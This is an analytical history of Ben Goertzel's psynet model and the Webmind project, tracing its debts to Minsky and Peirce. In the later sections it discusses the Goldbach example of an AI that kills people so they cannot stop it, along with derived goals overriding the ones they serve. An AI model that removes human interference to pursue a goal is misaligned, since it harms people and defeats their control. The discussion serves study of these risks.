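# The psynet model behind Webmind: its sources in complex-systems theory and the society of mind, and what they implied for AI safety

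## Goertzel, Webmind and the model in outline

The psynet model is a theory of mind that Ben Goertzel, an American mathematician and AI researcher, developed in a series of books in the 1990s. It describes a mind as a large population of small agents that recognize patterns in the world and in one another, and that continually create and destroy one another. From 1997 to 2001, the New York company Intelligenesis, later renamed Webmind Inc., tried to build a generally intelligent program, called Webmind, based on this theory. Its builders expected Webmind to eventually improve itself past human intelligence, which made the theory relevant to AI safety.

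### The books

Goertzel was born in 1966, entered university at fifteen and took a doctorate in mathematics. In a manuscript chapter, *Mind as a Complex System* (1996), he recalls deciding, "arrogantly enough", that AI research, psychology and the philosophy of mind had little to teach him about the mind. He hoped to find a language for it in mathematics instead. In his first year of graduate school he came across the library's shelf of general systems theory, an attempt to find principles common to systems of every kind. There he encountered the ideas of self-organization and autopoiesis, a system's continual production of its own components. He combined them with his existing conviction that every aspect of mind can be expressed in terms of patterns. A mind would then be a self-organizing network of patterns, and he still had to find out how the network was structured and how it organized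 itself.

According to Goertzel's draft *How the Brain Does It*, he did the essential part of that work while teaching mathematics at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. He then held posts in computer science in New Zealand and in psychology in Western Australia.

Goertzel developed the theory over four books, and the preface to the last, *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997), describes what each one added. *The Structure of Intelligence* (1993) laid the philosophical and mathematical groundwork, using the idea of pattern and tools from theoretical computer science. *The Evolving Mind* (1993) treated natural selection in the same terms and argued that thought evolves. *Chaotic Logic* (1994) introduced the "cognitive equation", a formalism for the structure and dynamics of mind, and applied it to subjects including logic, belief systems and personality. By Goertzel's account, this third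 book was the furthest from mainstream science. In the 1997 book he tried to bring the theory back towards the mainstream by connecting it with established models of complex systems, and he called the whole theory the "psynet model" (psy for mind, net for network).

In the 1996 manuscript, Goertzel offered the theory as a way of understanding things and conceded that nobody had proved it. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), a memoir of the company, he wrote that he had struggled for years to turn his ideas into a fully rigorous mathematical theory and had failed. He added that the model ruled out some ways of building a thinking machine and pointed in a general direction, but did not specify how to build one. A theory this loose is hard to test by building something, because much of the blame for Webmind's failure belongs to engineering choices that the model left open, as would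 much of the credit if it had worked.

### The company

In late 1996 Lisa Pazer, who had recently left a job as a Wall Street market analyst, found an article of Goertzel's on the Web. It described a "global brain", an intelligence that he expected to emerge from the world's computer networks. Goertzel, then in Perth, moved back to the United States in early 1997 and began writing code that April. The trade journalist John Rogers and the company's press release, Intelligenesis (1999), date the founding to 1997 and name Goertzel and Pazer as the founders, while Goertzel counts six co-founders in his memoir. Pazer's family provided the first funding in early 1998, enough for a few months, and an article in the *Wall Street Journal* then brought in money from a number of wealthy readers.

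The company planned to pay for the thinking machine by selling pieces of it, first a program that predicted financial markets from the news and later a tool for sorting documents. By April 1999, when the former banker Andy Siciliano became chief executive, it had more than 50 staff. At one point it had 130, 60 of them in Brazil. Many of them worked on products. Goertzel (2001), in *The Webmind AI Engine*, puts the group building the AI at 50 scientists and engineers at its peak. The Real AI Institute, a non-profit that members of the group set up afterwards, gives 45.

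Then the market for technology companies collapsed. An overseas media company pulled out of a promised investment after eight months of negotiation, and much of the replacement money also fell through. In a notice, Webmind Inc. called a Chapter 7 bankruptcy, the American procedure for liquidating a company, "extremely likely" in mid-April 2001. The company closed on April 2 according to Goertzel's memoir, or April 1 according to the Real AI Institute's page. The software was at version 0.5 and ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to teach it seriously. Fewer than half of the AI staff carried on through the institute, and Goertzel and former colleagues later designed a successor system, Novamente.

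Goertzel's forecasts made safety a practical question. In April 2001 he predicted a first complete version within 18 to 24 months of new funding, and within another couple of years a program that could rewrite its own source code and so grow more intelligent at an accelerating pace.

An AI's rewriting of its own program, especially to become more intelligent, is usually called self-modification. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, uses the term Friendly AI for an AI whose designers intend it to act for the good of humans and to keep wanting to. Most of the difficulty is in making that motivation last, since a program that can rewrite its code may also be able to rewrite its aims.

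Webmind's builders seem to have believed their timetable, so when they argued about safety, they had in mind a machine they expected to have within a few years. The Real AI Institute planned to put a "baby" digital mind on its website by the end of March 2002, provided that donors covered the team's living expenses. Outsiders had reason to doubt the timetable. According to the 1999 press release, Webmind 1.0 was due by the end of that year, but two years later there was only version 0.5.

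### Emergence, self-organization and attractors

The model takes its vocabulary from complexity science. In *Faces of Psychological Complexity*, Goertzel describes a complex system as one in which nonlinear interactions between the parts dominate the dynamics, and whose behavior can be understood through the resulting emergent properties.

Goertzel calls a pattern emergent when it appears in a whole but not in any of its parts alone. His example is a sentence with a semicolon in the middle, whose meaning is present only when the two halves are side by side. Emergence in this sense is neither mysterious nor rare. If two clauses can produce it, calling the mind emergent is a fairly weak claim until someone specifies which patterns emerge, and from what.

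Self-organization is the formation of order through local interactions, without a central designer or controller. The standard example is a crystal, and Goertzel used it too. He had read in a children's book how a tiny seed could spread its pattern over a large area, and he wondered whether a mind might grow in a computer the same way.

A bowl with two hollows separated by a low ridge illustrates the other two terms. A marble released anywhere in the bowl rolls about until it comes to rest in one of the hollows. Each resting place is an attractor, a state (or set of states) that a changing system tends towards and then stays in. A hollow's basin of attraction is the set of all starting points from which the marble ends up there. After a light push the marble rolls back, but if a push carries it over the ridge, it settles in the other hollow. A lecture from Complexity Explorer, a site that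 teaches complex systems, uses the example of a plain bowl, in which a marble pushed hard enough to hop over the rim has left the basin.

An attractor can also be a cycle that the system repeats, or something more irregular. *Dynamics, Evolution, Autopoiesis* (1997), the opening chapter of Goertzel's fourth book, defines an attractor as a characteristic behavior of a system. It adds that for many systems the initial state is "almost irrelevant", since the system drifts into one of a few such behaviors wherever it begins. As with the marble, the starting point hardly matters within a basin, but it determines which basin the system is in. A designer can't direct every agent in a self-organizing system, but may be able to determine which attractor the system reaches by choosing where it starts.

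Nobody can draw the attractors of a mind the way one can draw the bowl a marble settles in. The same chapter concedes that most of the hard mathematical results about attractors concern systems with only a handful of variables. The psynet model's description of a thought as an attractor therefore provides a way of thinking about thoughts, but very few theorems about them.

### The model

In the psynet model, a mind is a system of agents that can transform, create and destroy one another. Goertzel calls these agents magicians. Many magicians act by recognizing patterns in the world or in other magicians. Some groups of magicians keep producing their own members, and these groups are the mind's thoughts, feelings and beliefs. Each group is an attractor, and the attractors join into a network of larger ones. This network is a dual network, in which a hierarchy of control is aligned with a web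 of association. The mind's self consists of the magicians whose task is to recognize the whole mind as a pattern.

This outline combines two of Goertzel's lists. *The Psynet Model* (Goertzel, 1997) gives five principles, from magicians to the dual network. In the April 2001 article, he gives eight points, renames the magicians "actors", and adds the self, the passing of attention between related actors, and reasoning.

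Here, a "pattern" in an entity is a process that is simpler than the entity and whose result is a good approximation of it. For example, a one-line program that prints a thousand digits alternating between 0 and 1 is a pattern in that string of digits, because it reproduces the string and is much shorter. Similarly, the generalization "birds fly" stands in for many separate observations of birds.

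Each magician acts, helps to produce others and soon perishes, so anything durable in the mind has to be something that the magicians keep remaking. In a self-producing group where A produces B and B produces A, the pair can persist even though every individual copy of A and B disappears. Goertzel calls such a group a structural conspiracy when its members are pattern-recognizing magicians.

The 2001 article compares the dual network to a library catalogue. Each topic has links to related topics, which form the web of association, and to broader and narrower topics, which form the hierarchy. In a mind, the hierarchy handles perception, building lines up into shapes and shapes into scenes, and action, breaking down a general intention to throw a ball into commands to particular muscles. The web is memory, where one thing calls up another. Goertzel's central claim about the two is that a single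 network does both jobs, so whenever memory reorganizes itself, the control of perception and action also changes.

In the model, a mind reasons because its memory is finite. It remembers that birds fly but forgets most of the birds it has seen. Even if it has forgotten or never saw a bird falling, it can infer that birds can fall from the generalizations that birds fly and that flying objects can fall. The self is also a generalization, supported only by patchy memories. A mind forms it from its internal perceptions, the results of its actions, how others judge it and what it observes in similar minds. Goertzel thought a self could form without a society of similar minds, but that this would be vastly harder.

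Intelligence is defined separately, as the ability to achieve complex goals in a complex environment. This definition describes only behavior and does not restrict the goals, so a system could satisfy it completely while pursuing aims nobody would want it to have.

### Judging an intellectual debt

Nearly every part of this outline has a precedent in philosophy, biology, mathematics or earlier AI research. The evidence on whether Goertzel took a given part from a particular predecessor falls into three levels of strength.

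The 2001 article names the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, along with Nietzsche and Leibniz, as inspirations for the theory. Such an explicit acknowledgement is strong evidence of influence, but acknowledgements depend on memory. Goertzel once thought his idea that mind is pattern was completely original. In 1996 he suspected that it came from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, which he had read at twelve. A missing acknowledgement is therefore weak evidence that a source had no influence, and a tentative one like this deserves less weight than a definite one.

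A borrowed formal construction is good evidence of influence even where the author doesn't credit its source, because two people seldom arrive separately at the same details of a definition or algorithm. Goertzel, for example, measures the simplicity of a process by the length of a computer program, an idea from algorithmic information theory. In this case he also names Gregory Chaitin, one of the theory's founders.

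Resemblance alone is weak evidence of influence, as the company's history shows. Goertzel formed his idea of the global brain before learning that the Russian computer scientist Valentin Turchin had published similar ideas in the early 1970s. Anton Kolonin, a programmer in Novosibirsk, had his own project for visualizing the global brain before he joined the company, and he too had named it Webmind. The name alone would have suggested that one project borrowed from the other. The documented borrowing came later, by Goertzel's account, as Kolonin's key ideas gradually entered the design of the AI Engine.

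## Minsky's society of mind and the mind as many agents

When Goertzel published his first book, the best-known account of a mind made of many small agents was *The Society of Mind* (1986), in which Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, tried to explain how intelligence can come from unintelligent parts. Goertzel's own writings suggest that he owed the book rather little, although he certainly knew it, and Minsky's theory is similar enough to the psynet model that a reader could easily take it for the source.

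### How a society of mind works

The theory grew out of a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. The robot used a camera and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. Singh (2003) recounts in *Examining the Society of Mind* that no single method worked well even for seeing the blocks. The robot could rarely make out a shape by vision alone and also needed knowledge of what objects were likely to be there. Minsky and Papert concluded that only a society of different processes would work. This departed from the conventional view in AI that a problem solver should be "a single personality", as Allen Newell put it in 1962, exploring its goals with one context that it carries everywhere. Minsky and Papert started a joint book in the mid-1970s but gave it up because the ideas weren't ready, and Minsky carried on alone.

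In *The World of Blocks*, an early section of the 1986 book, Minsky works through the example of a child building a tower. An agent called Builder is in control, but it can only switch on other agents. One chooses a place for the tower, one called Add puts on a new block, and one decides whether the tower is high enough. Add in turn switches on Find, Get and Put. Find depends on See to locate a block, Get uses Grasp and Move to pick it up, and Put uses Move and Release to set it on top. These agents need others below them, down to those that control individual movements.

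Minsky's rule is that no agent may itself be intelligent. Whenever an agent turns out to have a complicated job, the theorist must replace it with a group of simpler ones. Otherwise the theory would resemble the nineteenth-century chess-playing machine that had a person hidden inside.

None of these parts knows how to build a tower. Minsky answers that Builder, seen from outside together with everything it controls, is an "agency" that knows how to build towers, while seen from inside it is an agent, a few switches that turn other switches on and off, and knows nothing. He concedes that a list of parts leaves much unexplained. For instance, Find must not pick a block that is already holding up the tower, so it has to interpret the scene according to what the whole agency is doing. Explaining how it does this requires a theory of what understanding is and how a machine could have a goal.

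Memory consists largely of K-lines, agents that each switch on a particular set of other agents. After solving a problem, a mind can form a K-line connected to the agents that took part. Activating it later puts the mind back into roughly the state that worked before. That state includes traces of the false starts, so the mind recovers both the solution and some of the experience of finding it. K-lines also represent things. Recognizing an apple activates a K-line that switches on agents for the apple's color, shape, taste and price, and for where to find one.

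Some agents deal only with other agents. Minsky divides the mind into an A-brain, which handles the outside world, and a B-brain, which watches the A-brain. If the A-brain is repeating itself without making progress, the B-brain can notice and interrupt it, whatever the problem is. Suppressors and censors guard against more specific mistakes. According to lecture slides from MIT Media Lab's *Society of Mind* (2015), a suppressor blocks the action after a bad idea has occurred, while a censor intercepts the states of mind that usually come before the idea. Minsky suggested that such knowledge of what not to do might make up most of what people know.

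In Minsky's theory, no agent oversees the whole mind. His example is a person walking around a room with a cup of tea while talking to friends. Separate agents grip the cup, keep it level and move the body, and none of them has anything to do with the conversation. Closer To Truth's *Minsky's Society of Mind* quotes his later remark that each part of the brain can get some idea of what other parts are doing, but "there's no place that knows everything". People's ideas about themselves are, in this theory, fragmentary self-images left over from earlier stages of development, and certain agencies compare present behavior with them.

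### The two models side by side

Minsky's agents are about the size of a subroutine. They differ widely in how they work and how they represent things, and mostly they switch one another on and off. The psynet model's magicians have more in common, since many of them recognize patterns. They can also do more to each other, since one can transform or destroy another.

Goertzel also doesn't follow Minsky in ruling out intelligent parts. In *Webmind*, an overview of the system, Goertzel (2001) allows that individual actors may have some intelligence, and describes each as having "its own little piece of consciousness", but he puts most of the intelligence in the relationships between actors. Minsky might have objected that this puts the chess player back inside the machine, but that objection only works if the parts need as much intelligence as the whole.

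The models also differ on where agents come from. In Minsky's model, infants are born with "protospecialists", evolved agencies that provide rough solutions to problems such as getting food and staying warm. Learning adds K-lines and, later, managers that control when to use existing skills. Children learn many of their goals from parents and others they are attached to, whose praise leads a child to seek out similar problems and whose censure leads the child to avoid them.

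Magicians, by contrast, produce one another, and Goertzel regards the mind as evolving by natural selection because it forgets the less useful ones. *From Complexity to Creativity* measures a magician's fitness by how much pattern emerges between it and its neighbors in the network. By this measure, fitness depends on how well a magician suits the rest of the mind, regardless of whether it suits the person who built the mind.

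Under Minsky's Principle of Non-Compromise, when two agents disagree, a manager treats the conflict as a sign that the mind has framed the problem badly. It brings in a third agent with a different point of view, from which the conflict may disappear, rather than averaging the two proposals.

The psynet model relies much more on competition. Some magicians have "antimagicians" that can annihilate them, and the rest compete for attention. In Webmind, attention meant processor time. The program calculated each node's importance from its activation, its recent usefulness and other factors, and gave more time to the important ones. A conflict could therefore end without any part of the system examining what it was about. This takes little computation and probably works most of the time, but it offers less assurance than a manager that must examine the disagreement.

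Goertzel's self, which draws on only patchy memories, is a rough summary, as are Minsky's self-images. This makes their accounts of the self closer than they seem, even though Goertzel's magicians that recognize the mind as a whole sound like the all-knowing place whose existence Minsky denied. Minsky's B-brain has the different job of catching errors in thinking, which it can do without any picture of the whole mind.

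The largest disagreement is over how much of a mind has to be designed in. Singh stresses that Minsky wasn't looking for a basic principle from which everything else would emerge. Evolution had produced the brain's specialized systems over hundreds of millions of years, and an early paper of Minsky's describes the agents as interacting "under elaborate genetic control". Anyone building such a mind would have to supply a great many mechanisms and make them work together.

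By contrast, Goertzel's central claim in *From Complexity to Creativity* (1997) is that self-producing groups of magicians must "spontaneously self-organize" into larger structures. A later chapter describes the mind as a "soup" of processes that lock into attractors.

Goertzel never consistently favored self-organization without hierarchical control, however. *Structure of Intelligence* (Goertzel, 1993) ends with a sketch of a thinking machine whose processors are stacked in levels, and each level selects and reorganizes the processors below it. He meant this hierarchy to add control to a self-organizing network like the one the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman had proposed for the brain. He suspected that Edelman's network had too little structure on its own and needed to be "steered" from outside.

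Webmind was even more elaborate, with about 100 types of node and separate components for jobs such as language and planning. Goertzel admitted in 2001 that such complexity could be aesthetically frustrating, but argued that trying to force the mind into a "false simplicity" would fail. Minsky had drawn much the same lesson from the blocks. But nearly all of Webmind's components ran on a common substrate of nodes and links, while Minsky's agents did not need to share a common form.

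This matters for safety because a builder can intervene in every designed part. Webmind's designers gave it a few basic goals, including making users happy and keeping memory use away from the danger level. The program was then supposed to form further goals of its own, either as means to these or as broader ends.

### What Goertzel credits to Minsky

In the introduction to his first book, *Structure of Intelligence*, Goertzel complains that many cognitive scientists regard the mind as a "hodge-podge of special-case algorithms" with no overarching structure, and he credits Minsky with summarizing this position nicely. The rest of the book argues that there is such a structure, which Goertzel calls the master network. He conjectures that it is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence.

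*Chaotic Logic* treats Minsky more generously. It groups *The Society of Mind* with George Kampis's *Self-Modifying Systems* and Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* as three recent works that treat mind, brain or complex systems in general as networks of interacting processes. Goertzel calls Minsky's theory "severely flawed" because it relies too much on rule-based AI programs, in which a programmer writes explicit rules for the machine to follow. He still considers it a significant advance on the usual "top-down" approach, and says he will go far beyond all three works.

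The criticism applies fairly to part of the theory. Minsky's main device for solving problems, the difference-engine, compares the present state with a desired one and acts to reduce each difference. He based it on the General Problem Solver, an early program by Newell and Herbert Simon. Other parts are nothing like rule-based AI. For example, agents that have no direct connection communicate over bundles of wires whose signals have no meaning at first. The sender attaches its K-lines to randomly chosen wires, and the receiver has to learn what the resulting signals mean. Singh writes that Minsky wanted, among other things, a framework that could include both symbolic programs and networks of simple, neuron-like elements.

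By 2001 Goertzel was treating Minsky as a precedent for his own view. In the Webmind overview he calls Peirce perhaps the most influential of the philosophers he had studied, and mentions Minsky, in one sentence and a footnote, among "others since Peirce" who saw the mind as a self-organizing network. He says his own view differs mainly because complex systems science led him to concentrate on the structures that emerge from particular kinds of agents.

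The same overview reviews other attempts to build a general AI, including Cyc, SOAR and the Cog robot, but leaves out Minsky. Pennachin and Goertzel also leave him out of the list of historical projects they drew up after Webmind had closed, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*. Little follows from these omissions, because the surveys mostly covered engineering projects and, according to Singh, hardly anyone had tried to implement much of Minsky's theory.

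Goertzel does not say in any of these passages that he got the idea of agents from Minsky. In his 1996 manuscript, *Unification of Science and Spirit*, he traces the model to Hofstadter and general systems theory instead. He recalls putting patterns and self-organization together "almost a decade" earlier, around the time Minsky's book came out. Minsky could still have influenced him, since Minsky had been publishing parts of the theory since the late 1970s and Goertzel had been reading about AI as a student.

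The psynet model doesn't appear to borrow Minsky's mechanisms. K-lines, censors and the Principle of Non-Compromise are absent from Goertzel's lists of the model's principles, and Minsky's theory has no equivalent of the dual network. Goertzel clearly knew the theory before he finished his own, but he gives it little acknowledgement, and the evidence that he built on it is weak. He seems to have used it mostly as a position to argue against.

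### Actors and magicians

Goertzel also relates his agents to a model from computer science, which they resemble more closely in form. In *Actors: A Model of Concurrent Computation in Distributed Systems*, Gul Agha defines an actor by how it responds to a message. The actor sends a finite set of messages to other actors, adopts a new behavior for handling the next message, and creates a finite set of new actors. A population of actors can therefore grow and change its own rules as it runs, much as a population of magicians does.

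Goertzel considers magicians more general than actors, because actors are a model for digital computers and the psynet model is supposed to cover human brains too. He argues that brains may be quantum systems, and that a magician in a quantum system could behave randomly, with an infinite set of possible messages, which would break Agha's requirement that the set be finite. This argument is loose, because a random process with infinitely many possible outcomes still produces only one at a time, so the set of messages actually sent could remain finite. Goertzel accepts that on a digital computer a magician is a special kind of actor that can destroy itself and keep changing internally when no messages arrive.

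Agha's model has a distant connection with Minsky, since it developed from the work of Carl Hewitt, who introduced actors in the 1970s in the circle around Minsky and Papert. Minsky and Papert had reservations about the approach because they thought most agents would be too simple to understand each other's languages. K-lines avoid this difficulty because the sender only has to switch on the right agents. Magicians are closer to Hewitt's and Agha's actors than to Minsky's agents, and by 2001 Goertzel had adopted the word "actors". However, he compares the two to show that his model fits well with distributed computing, and doesn't claim to have derived magicians from actors.

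### The Goldbach example

Minsky did worry about what an intelligent machine might do, at least according to Yudkowsky. In October 2000 a correspondent on a mailing list pointed out that Minsky had attended Yudkowsky's talk on Friendly AI at a recent gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organization concerned with future technologies. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: "friendly AI" research*, replied that Minsky hadn't got very far with the subject. As he remembered it, Minsky had said something to the effect that an AI told to solve the Goldbach conjecture might wipe everyone out to stop them from interfering. (The conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.)

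The AI in this example could harm people without being hostile to them. It has been told to find a proof, and it is more likely to succeed if people can't switch it off or take away its computers first. If following the instruction is its only goal, it has no reason to spare them. Yudkowsky described this as a subgoal trampling on a supergoal, presumably because solving the conjecture only mattered as a way of serving the people who had asked. He considered the problem elementary and wrote that he had given up on Minsky.

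This is second-hand evidence. Yudkowsky was paraphrasing from memory and thought little of the remark, so his message is decent evidence that Minsky raised a worry of this kind, but it doesn't reliably show how Minsky put it or how far he had thought it through.

The worry applies to Minsky's own theory. A difference-engine working on the conjecture would treat human interference as another difference to remove. Other agencies and censors might restrain it, but only if evolution, upbringing or a designer had put them there. Webmind would have faced a similar problem because it was meant to derive new goals from the ones its builders supplied, and a derived goal could dominate the goal it was supposed to serve.

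Goertzel was by then discussing Friendly AI with Yudkowsky on another mailing list. Yudkowsky reported that Goertzel seemed to expect an AI that would grow more intelligent slowly and still operate within a human economy. This fits the April 2001 overview, where Goertzel estimated that going from deliberate self-modification to superhuman intelligence would probably take years rather than hours. Yudkowsky thought a very rapid rise was more likely. He hoped to persuade Goertzel of this, or at least that they should design for a rapid rise anyway.

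## Peirce's law of mind and the definition of meaning

Goertzel gives Charles S. Peirce far more credit than he gives Minsky. He names Peirce as the source of the model's basic rule for how attention moves through a mind, and he uses Peirce's categories to describe what a mind consists of. His definition of a pattern also closely resembles Peirce's account of signs, although it is harder to establish that he drew it from Peirce.

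### The law in Peirce's essay

Peirce (1892), in *The Law of Mind*, holds that mind has only one law, which is that ideas tend to spread continuously and to affect other ideas that stand to them in "a peculiar relation of affectibility". As ideas spread, they lose intensity, and especially the power to affect others, but become more general and merge with other ideas.

Peirce's example is his memory of the color of a cardinal's robes, which he hadn't seen for many years. The memory had grown dim, but he didn't remember the color itself as dim. The idea had lost force and gained generality. It was now so weak, and called up so many neighboring shades, that he could no longer pick out the original.

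Much of the essay is about how one idea can affect another. Peirce takes an idea to be an event in one person's consciousness. Once the event is over, any apparent recurrence is a new idea, so it is unclear how a past idea could act on a present one. He answers that consciousness is continuous. At any moment it covers an infinitesimal stretch of time, and each stretch overlaps the next, so an unbroken series of steps joins the past to the present. Influence runs only from earlier states to later ones. If one state affects a second and the second affects a third, the first also affects the third, but more weakly.

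Peirce qualifies this law in two ways that matter to anyone hoping to program it. He thinks the mind obeys it loosely, under "gentle forces" that only make a given reaction more likely. He argues that without some remaining arbitrariness, habits would become rigid and no new ones could form. He also declines to say how strongly the law acts. That seems to depend on special rules, or at least nobody yet knows the answer.

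In his April 2001 article, Goertzel quotes the law and restates it in modern terms, describing the mind as an associative memory network in which each idea is an active agent that keeps acting on the ideas associated with it. This version keeps the spreading of ideas but drops the continuity, because a network consists of separate nodes and activity jumps from one to the next. Peirce would probably have thought this a large omission, since he wrote the essay mainly to show what follows from taking continuity as fundamental.

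### First, Second, Third and an added Fourth

Peirce sorted all phenomena into three categories, which he called First, Second and Third. First is being, independent of anything else. Goertzel's *The Hidden Pattern* (2006) quotes Peirce's example of a magenta color that fills someone's whole consciousness, with no memory or thought left to compare it with. Second is reaction, as when a blindfolded person runs into a post. Third is mediation, where one thing brings two others into relation. Habits, general rules and the law of mind belong to Third.

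The 2001 article applies these categories to software. An idea in Webmind begins as First, a distinct software object. Its interactions with other objects are Second, and the patterns of relationship that these produce are Third. Goertzel adds another category, Fourth or synergy, for the stable, self-sustaining ideas that develop over time. He credits the suggestion to his friend Kent Palmer, a philosopher with whom he had long e-mail discussions between 1994 and 1997. He also cites the psychologist Carl Jung, who treated the number four as an archetype of wholeness.

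Peirce believed that three categories were enough, because any relation among four or more things can be built up from relations among three. Goertzel's Fourth is a network of relationships that has some wholeness of its own, and he stresses that not every collection of relationships qualifies. It doesn't directly contradict Peirce, since it isn't a relation with four terms. But that also makes it an odd addition to a series in which, as Goertzel explains it, the simplest case of each category has as many elements as the category's number.

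Fourth is a more useful label in engineering. According to Goertzel, the design of Novamente, Webmind's successor, focuses on building things at the levels of Second and Third so that others emerge at the levels of Third and Fourth. The designers could therefore influence anything at the level of Fourth, including the system's stable ideas, but couldn't write it directly.

First has no engineering role. Goertzel identifies it with raw consciousness, which he believes every system has to some degree. He concedes that nobody can test this.

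### From signs to patterns

Peirce's theory of signs applies his category of Third. In this theory, a sign stands for an object through an interpretant, which is roughly the thought the sign produces in someone who understands it. Smoke is a sign of fire because it leads an observer to think of fire, and the sign relation requires the smoke, the fire and the thought.

Goertzel's definition of a pattern has the same three-part form. In 1999 he set out the psynet model as a series of 37 observations, the first of which defines a pattern as "a representation as something simpler". Representation involves three entities: A, the thing represented; B, the thing that represents it; and C, which recognizes B as a representation of A. He writes this as C(B) = A, meaning that C transforms B into A. Judging simplicity also requires a way to assign each entity a number or a place in some other ordering.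 If B is simpler than A, then B is a pattern in A.

In the earlier example of a thousand alternating digits, A is the string, B is the one-line program and C is the computer that runs it. If C already stored the string, B could be a single keystroke, and then even a random string would contain a pattern. To rule this out, one has to count the size of C as well or restrict which transformations are allowed. The 1999 text leaves the choice of transformations to whoever is looking for the pattern.

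Goertzel also infers from the formula that mind is intrinsically dynamic, because C changes B into A. The argument is weak, since a mathematical function can turn one thing into another without anything happening in time. But the model doesn't depend on it, because its magicians act on one another anyway.

The meaning of an entity A is the set of all patterns associated with it. A pattern can be associated with A by being a pattern in A, by emerging when A is combined with another entity B (written A#B), or by occurring close to A in space and time. The set is fuzzy, so patterns can belong to it to different degrees, much as a reddish orange belongs partly to the reds.

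Goertzel illustrates this with the word "two". Webmind could learn from text how the word combines with other words, but that is only part of its meaning. To learn the rest, the program had to connect the word with situations in its own experience, such as two users being logged on or two kinds of data file coming in.

The amount of meaning an entity has is the sum of the degrees to which patterns belong to its meaning. Goertzel also uses this quantity to measure complexity, so in his definition of intelligence a "complex" goal or environment is one that contains a lot of pattern. The sum must not count the same pattern twice under different descriptions. He leaves how to ensure this as a problem for algorithmic information theory.

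### Three measures of shared meaning

Goertzel gives three formulas for how much meaning two entities share. In these, m(A) is the meaning of A, m(A) ∩ m(B) is the set of patterns A and B have in common, and m(A) ∪ m(B) is the set of patterns that belong to at least one of them.

In a simplified example, a pattern belongs to a meaning either completely or not at all, so the size of a set is the number of patterns in it. A has six patterns and B has four, and they share three, so m(A) ∪ m(B) contains seven. Two more patterns appear only in the combination A#B. Each formula divides the size of some set by the size of m(A) ∪ m(B).

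| Kind of sharing | Set whose size goes on top | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | m(A) ∩ m(B) | 3/7 |
| Asymmetric | m(A), or m(B) for the other direction | 6/7 for A, 4/7 for B |
| Emergent | m(A#B) − m(A) − m(B) | 2/7 |

The symmetric measure, known in statistics as the Jaccard index, captures similarity. Goertzel uses the asymmetric measure for categories, where one entity includes much of another's meaning. The emergent measure covers pairs like the two halves of a sentence, which may have little in common but produce something new together.

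The formulas have problems. The asymmetric measure can be high even when A and B share no patterns. If B had just one pattern, and A lacked it, the total would still be seven and A would still score 6/7. A better measure would be the fraction of B's patterns that A also has, which is 3/4 in the original example and 0 when there is no overlap.

The emergent measure works only if the minus signs mean removing the members of one set from another, since subtracting the sizes would give 9 − 6 − 4, or −1. The measure also conflicts with the definition of meaning. Goertzel includes in m(A) any patterns that emerge between A and other entities, so the two extra patterns already belong to m(A) and m(B), and removing those sets leaves nothing. The result is 2/7 only if m(A) is limited to the patterns in A alone. Both faults are easy to fix, but they suggest that the formulas were a rough sketch.

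### Attention follows meaning

Goertzel's basic law of mental dynamics is that a magician passes some of its attention to other magicians with which it shares meaning. Having attention means being allowed to transform other magicians. He attributes the law to Peirce, but substitutes shared meaning for the "peculiar relation of affectibility", which in Peirce's essay is mostly a matter of time and continuity.

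Suppose that A has 10 units of attention and passes on half of it, divided in proportion to symmetric sharing. If B shares 3/7 with A and another magician, D, shares 1/7, then B receives 3.75 units and D receives 1.25. If they also pass on half of what they received, the attention weakens as it spreads, as Peirce's law requires. But Goertzel's law specifies only "some" attention, so the one-half and the proportional split are assumptions made for this example. Webmind's programmers had to make such choices themselves and used a variant of standard neural network mathematics.

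In the ordinary artificial neural network that Goertzel (1999) describes in *Mind as Network and Emergence*, each neuron receives signals through weighted connections. The neuron adds up its recent weighted inputs, with positive weights raising the total and negative weights lowering it. If the total exceeds a threshold, the neuron fires and outputs 1; otherwise it outputs 0. For instance, a neuron with a threshold of 1 and two active inputs weighted 0.6 and 0.5 fires, because the total is 1.1. If a third input weighted −0.3 is also active, the total falls to 0.8 and the neuron does not fire.

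Signals in this kind of network don't fade as they travel, because every neuron that fires sends out a full 1. The network also has inhibition, which the attention law lacks because two magicians can't share a negative amount of meaning. The psynet model has to get its suppression from antimagicians and from competition for limited attention.

The more important difference is that a link in the psynet model is supposed to reflect how much meaning its two ends share, whereas a weight in a neural network can be any number that makes the network perform well. Goertzel considered this an advantage because he wanted a rule with psychological importance rather than one that loosely imitated the brain.

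However, he also says that the law fits neural networks perfectly if one assumes that groups of neurons share meaning when they are strongly interconnected. On that assumption, the law means little more than that activity travels along strong connections. It becomes a substantive claim only if shared meaning can be measured independently of the connections, as the three formulas are meant to do. Webmind fell between these two cases. It treated a node's table of links as its meaning, so attention followed meaning by construction, but whether the links matched patterns that the nodes really shared depended on the software agents that built them.

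### How much came from Peirce

Peirce's law supports a rule of this general kind, but it gives no reason to prefer Goertzel's rule to many others. A system that spread attention between ideas merely because they had once occurred together would satisfy the law about as well. Peirce's essay contains no measure of relatedness based on shared patterns and does not specify how strong the effect is.

Goertzel had grounds besides Peirce for linking ideas by shared pattern. *The Structure of Thought* (1994), a chapter of *Chaotic Logic*, describes a memory that connects each item to the patterns in it, so that short paths join items with patterns in common. In support, Goertzel cites priming experiments, in which people who have just heard the word "cat" identify a picture of a dog slightly faster than people who have just heard "car". He also cites the associative memories that Teuvo Kohonen and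 Pentti Kanerva designed for computers, but doesn't mention Peirce in that passage.

In the preface to *The Hidden Pattern*, Goertzel recalls that the idea that mind is pattern came to him in 1982, when he was sixteen and hadn't yet read Peirce. He read Peirce over the next couple of years and found the work familiar but frustratingly undeveloped. This was still well before his first book, so Peirce could easily have influenced how the theory took shape. The explicit acknowledgements are strong evidence of a debt to Peirce for the law of mind and the categories. For the formula C(B) = A, the evidence is mainly its resemblance to Peirce's ideas. The 1999 text introduces the formula without mentioning Peirce, although the 2006 book does classify patterns as Thirds.

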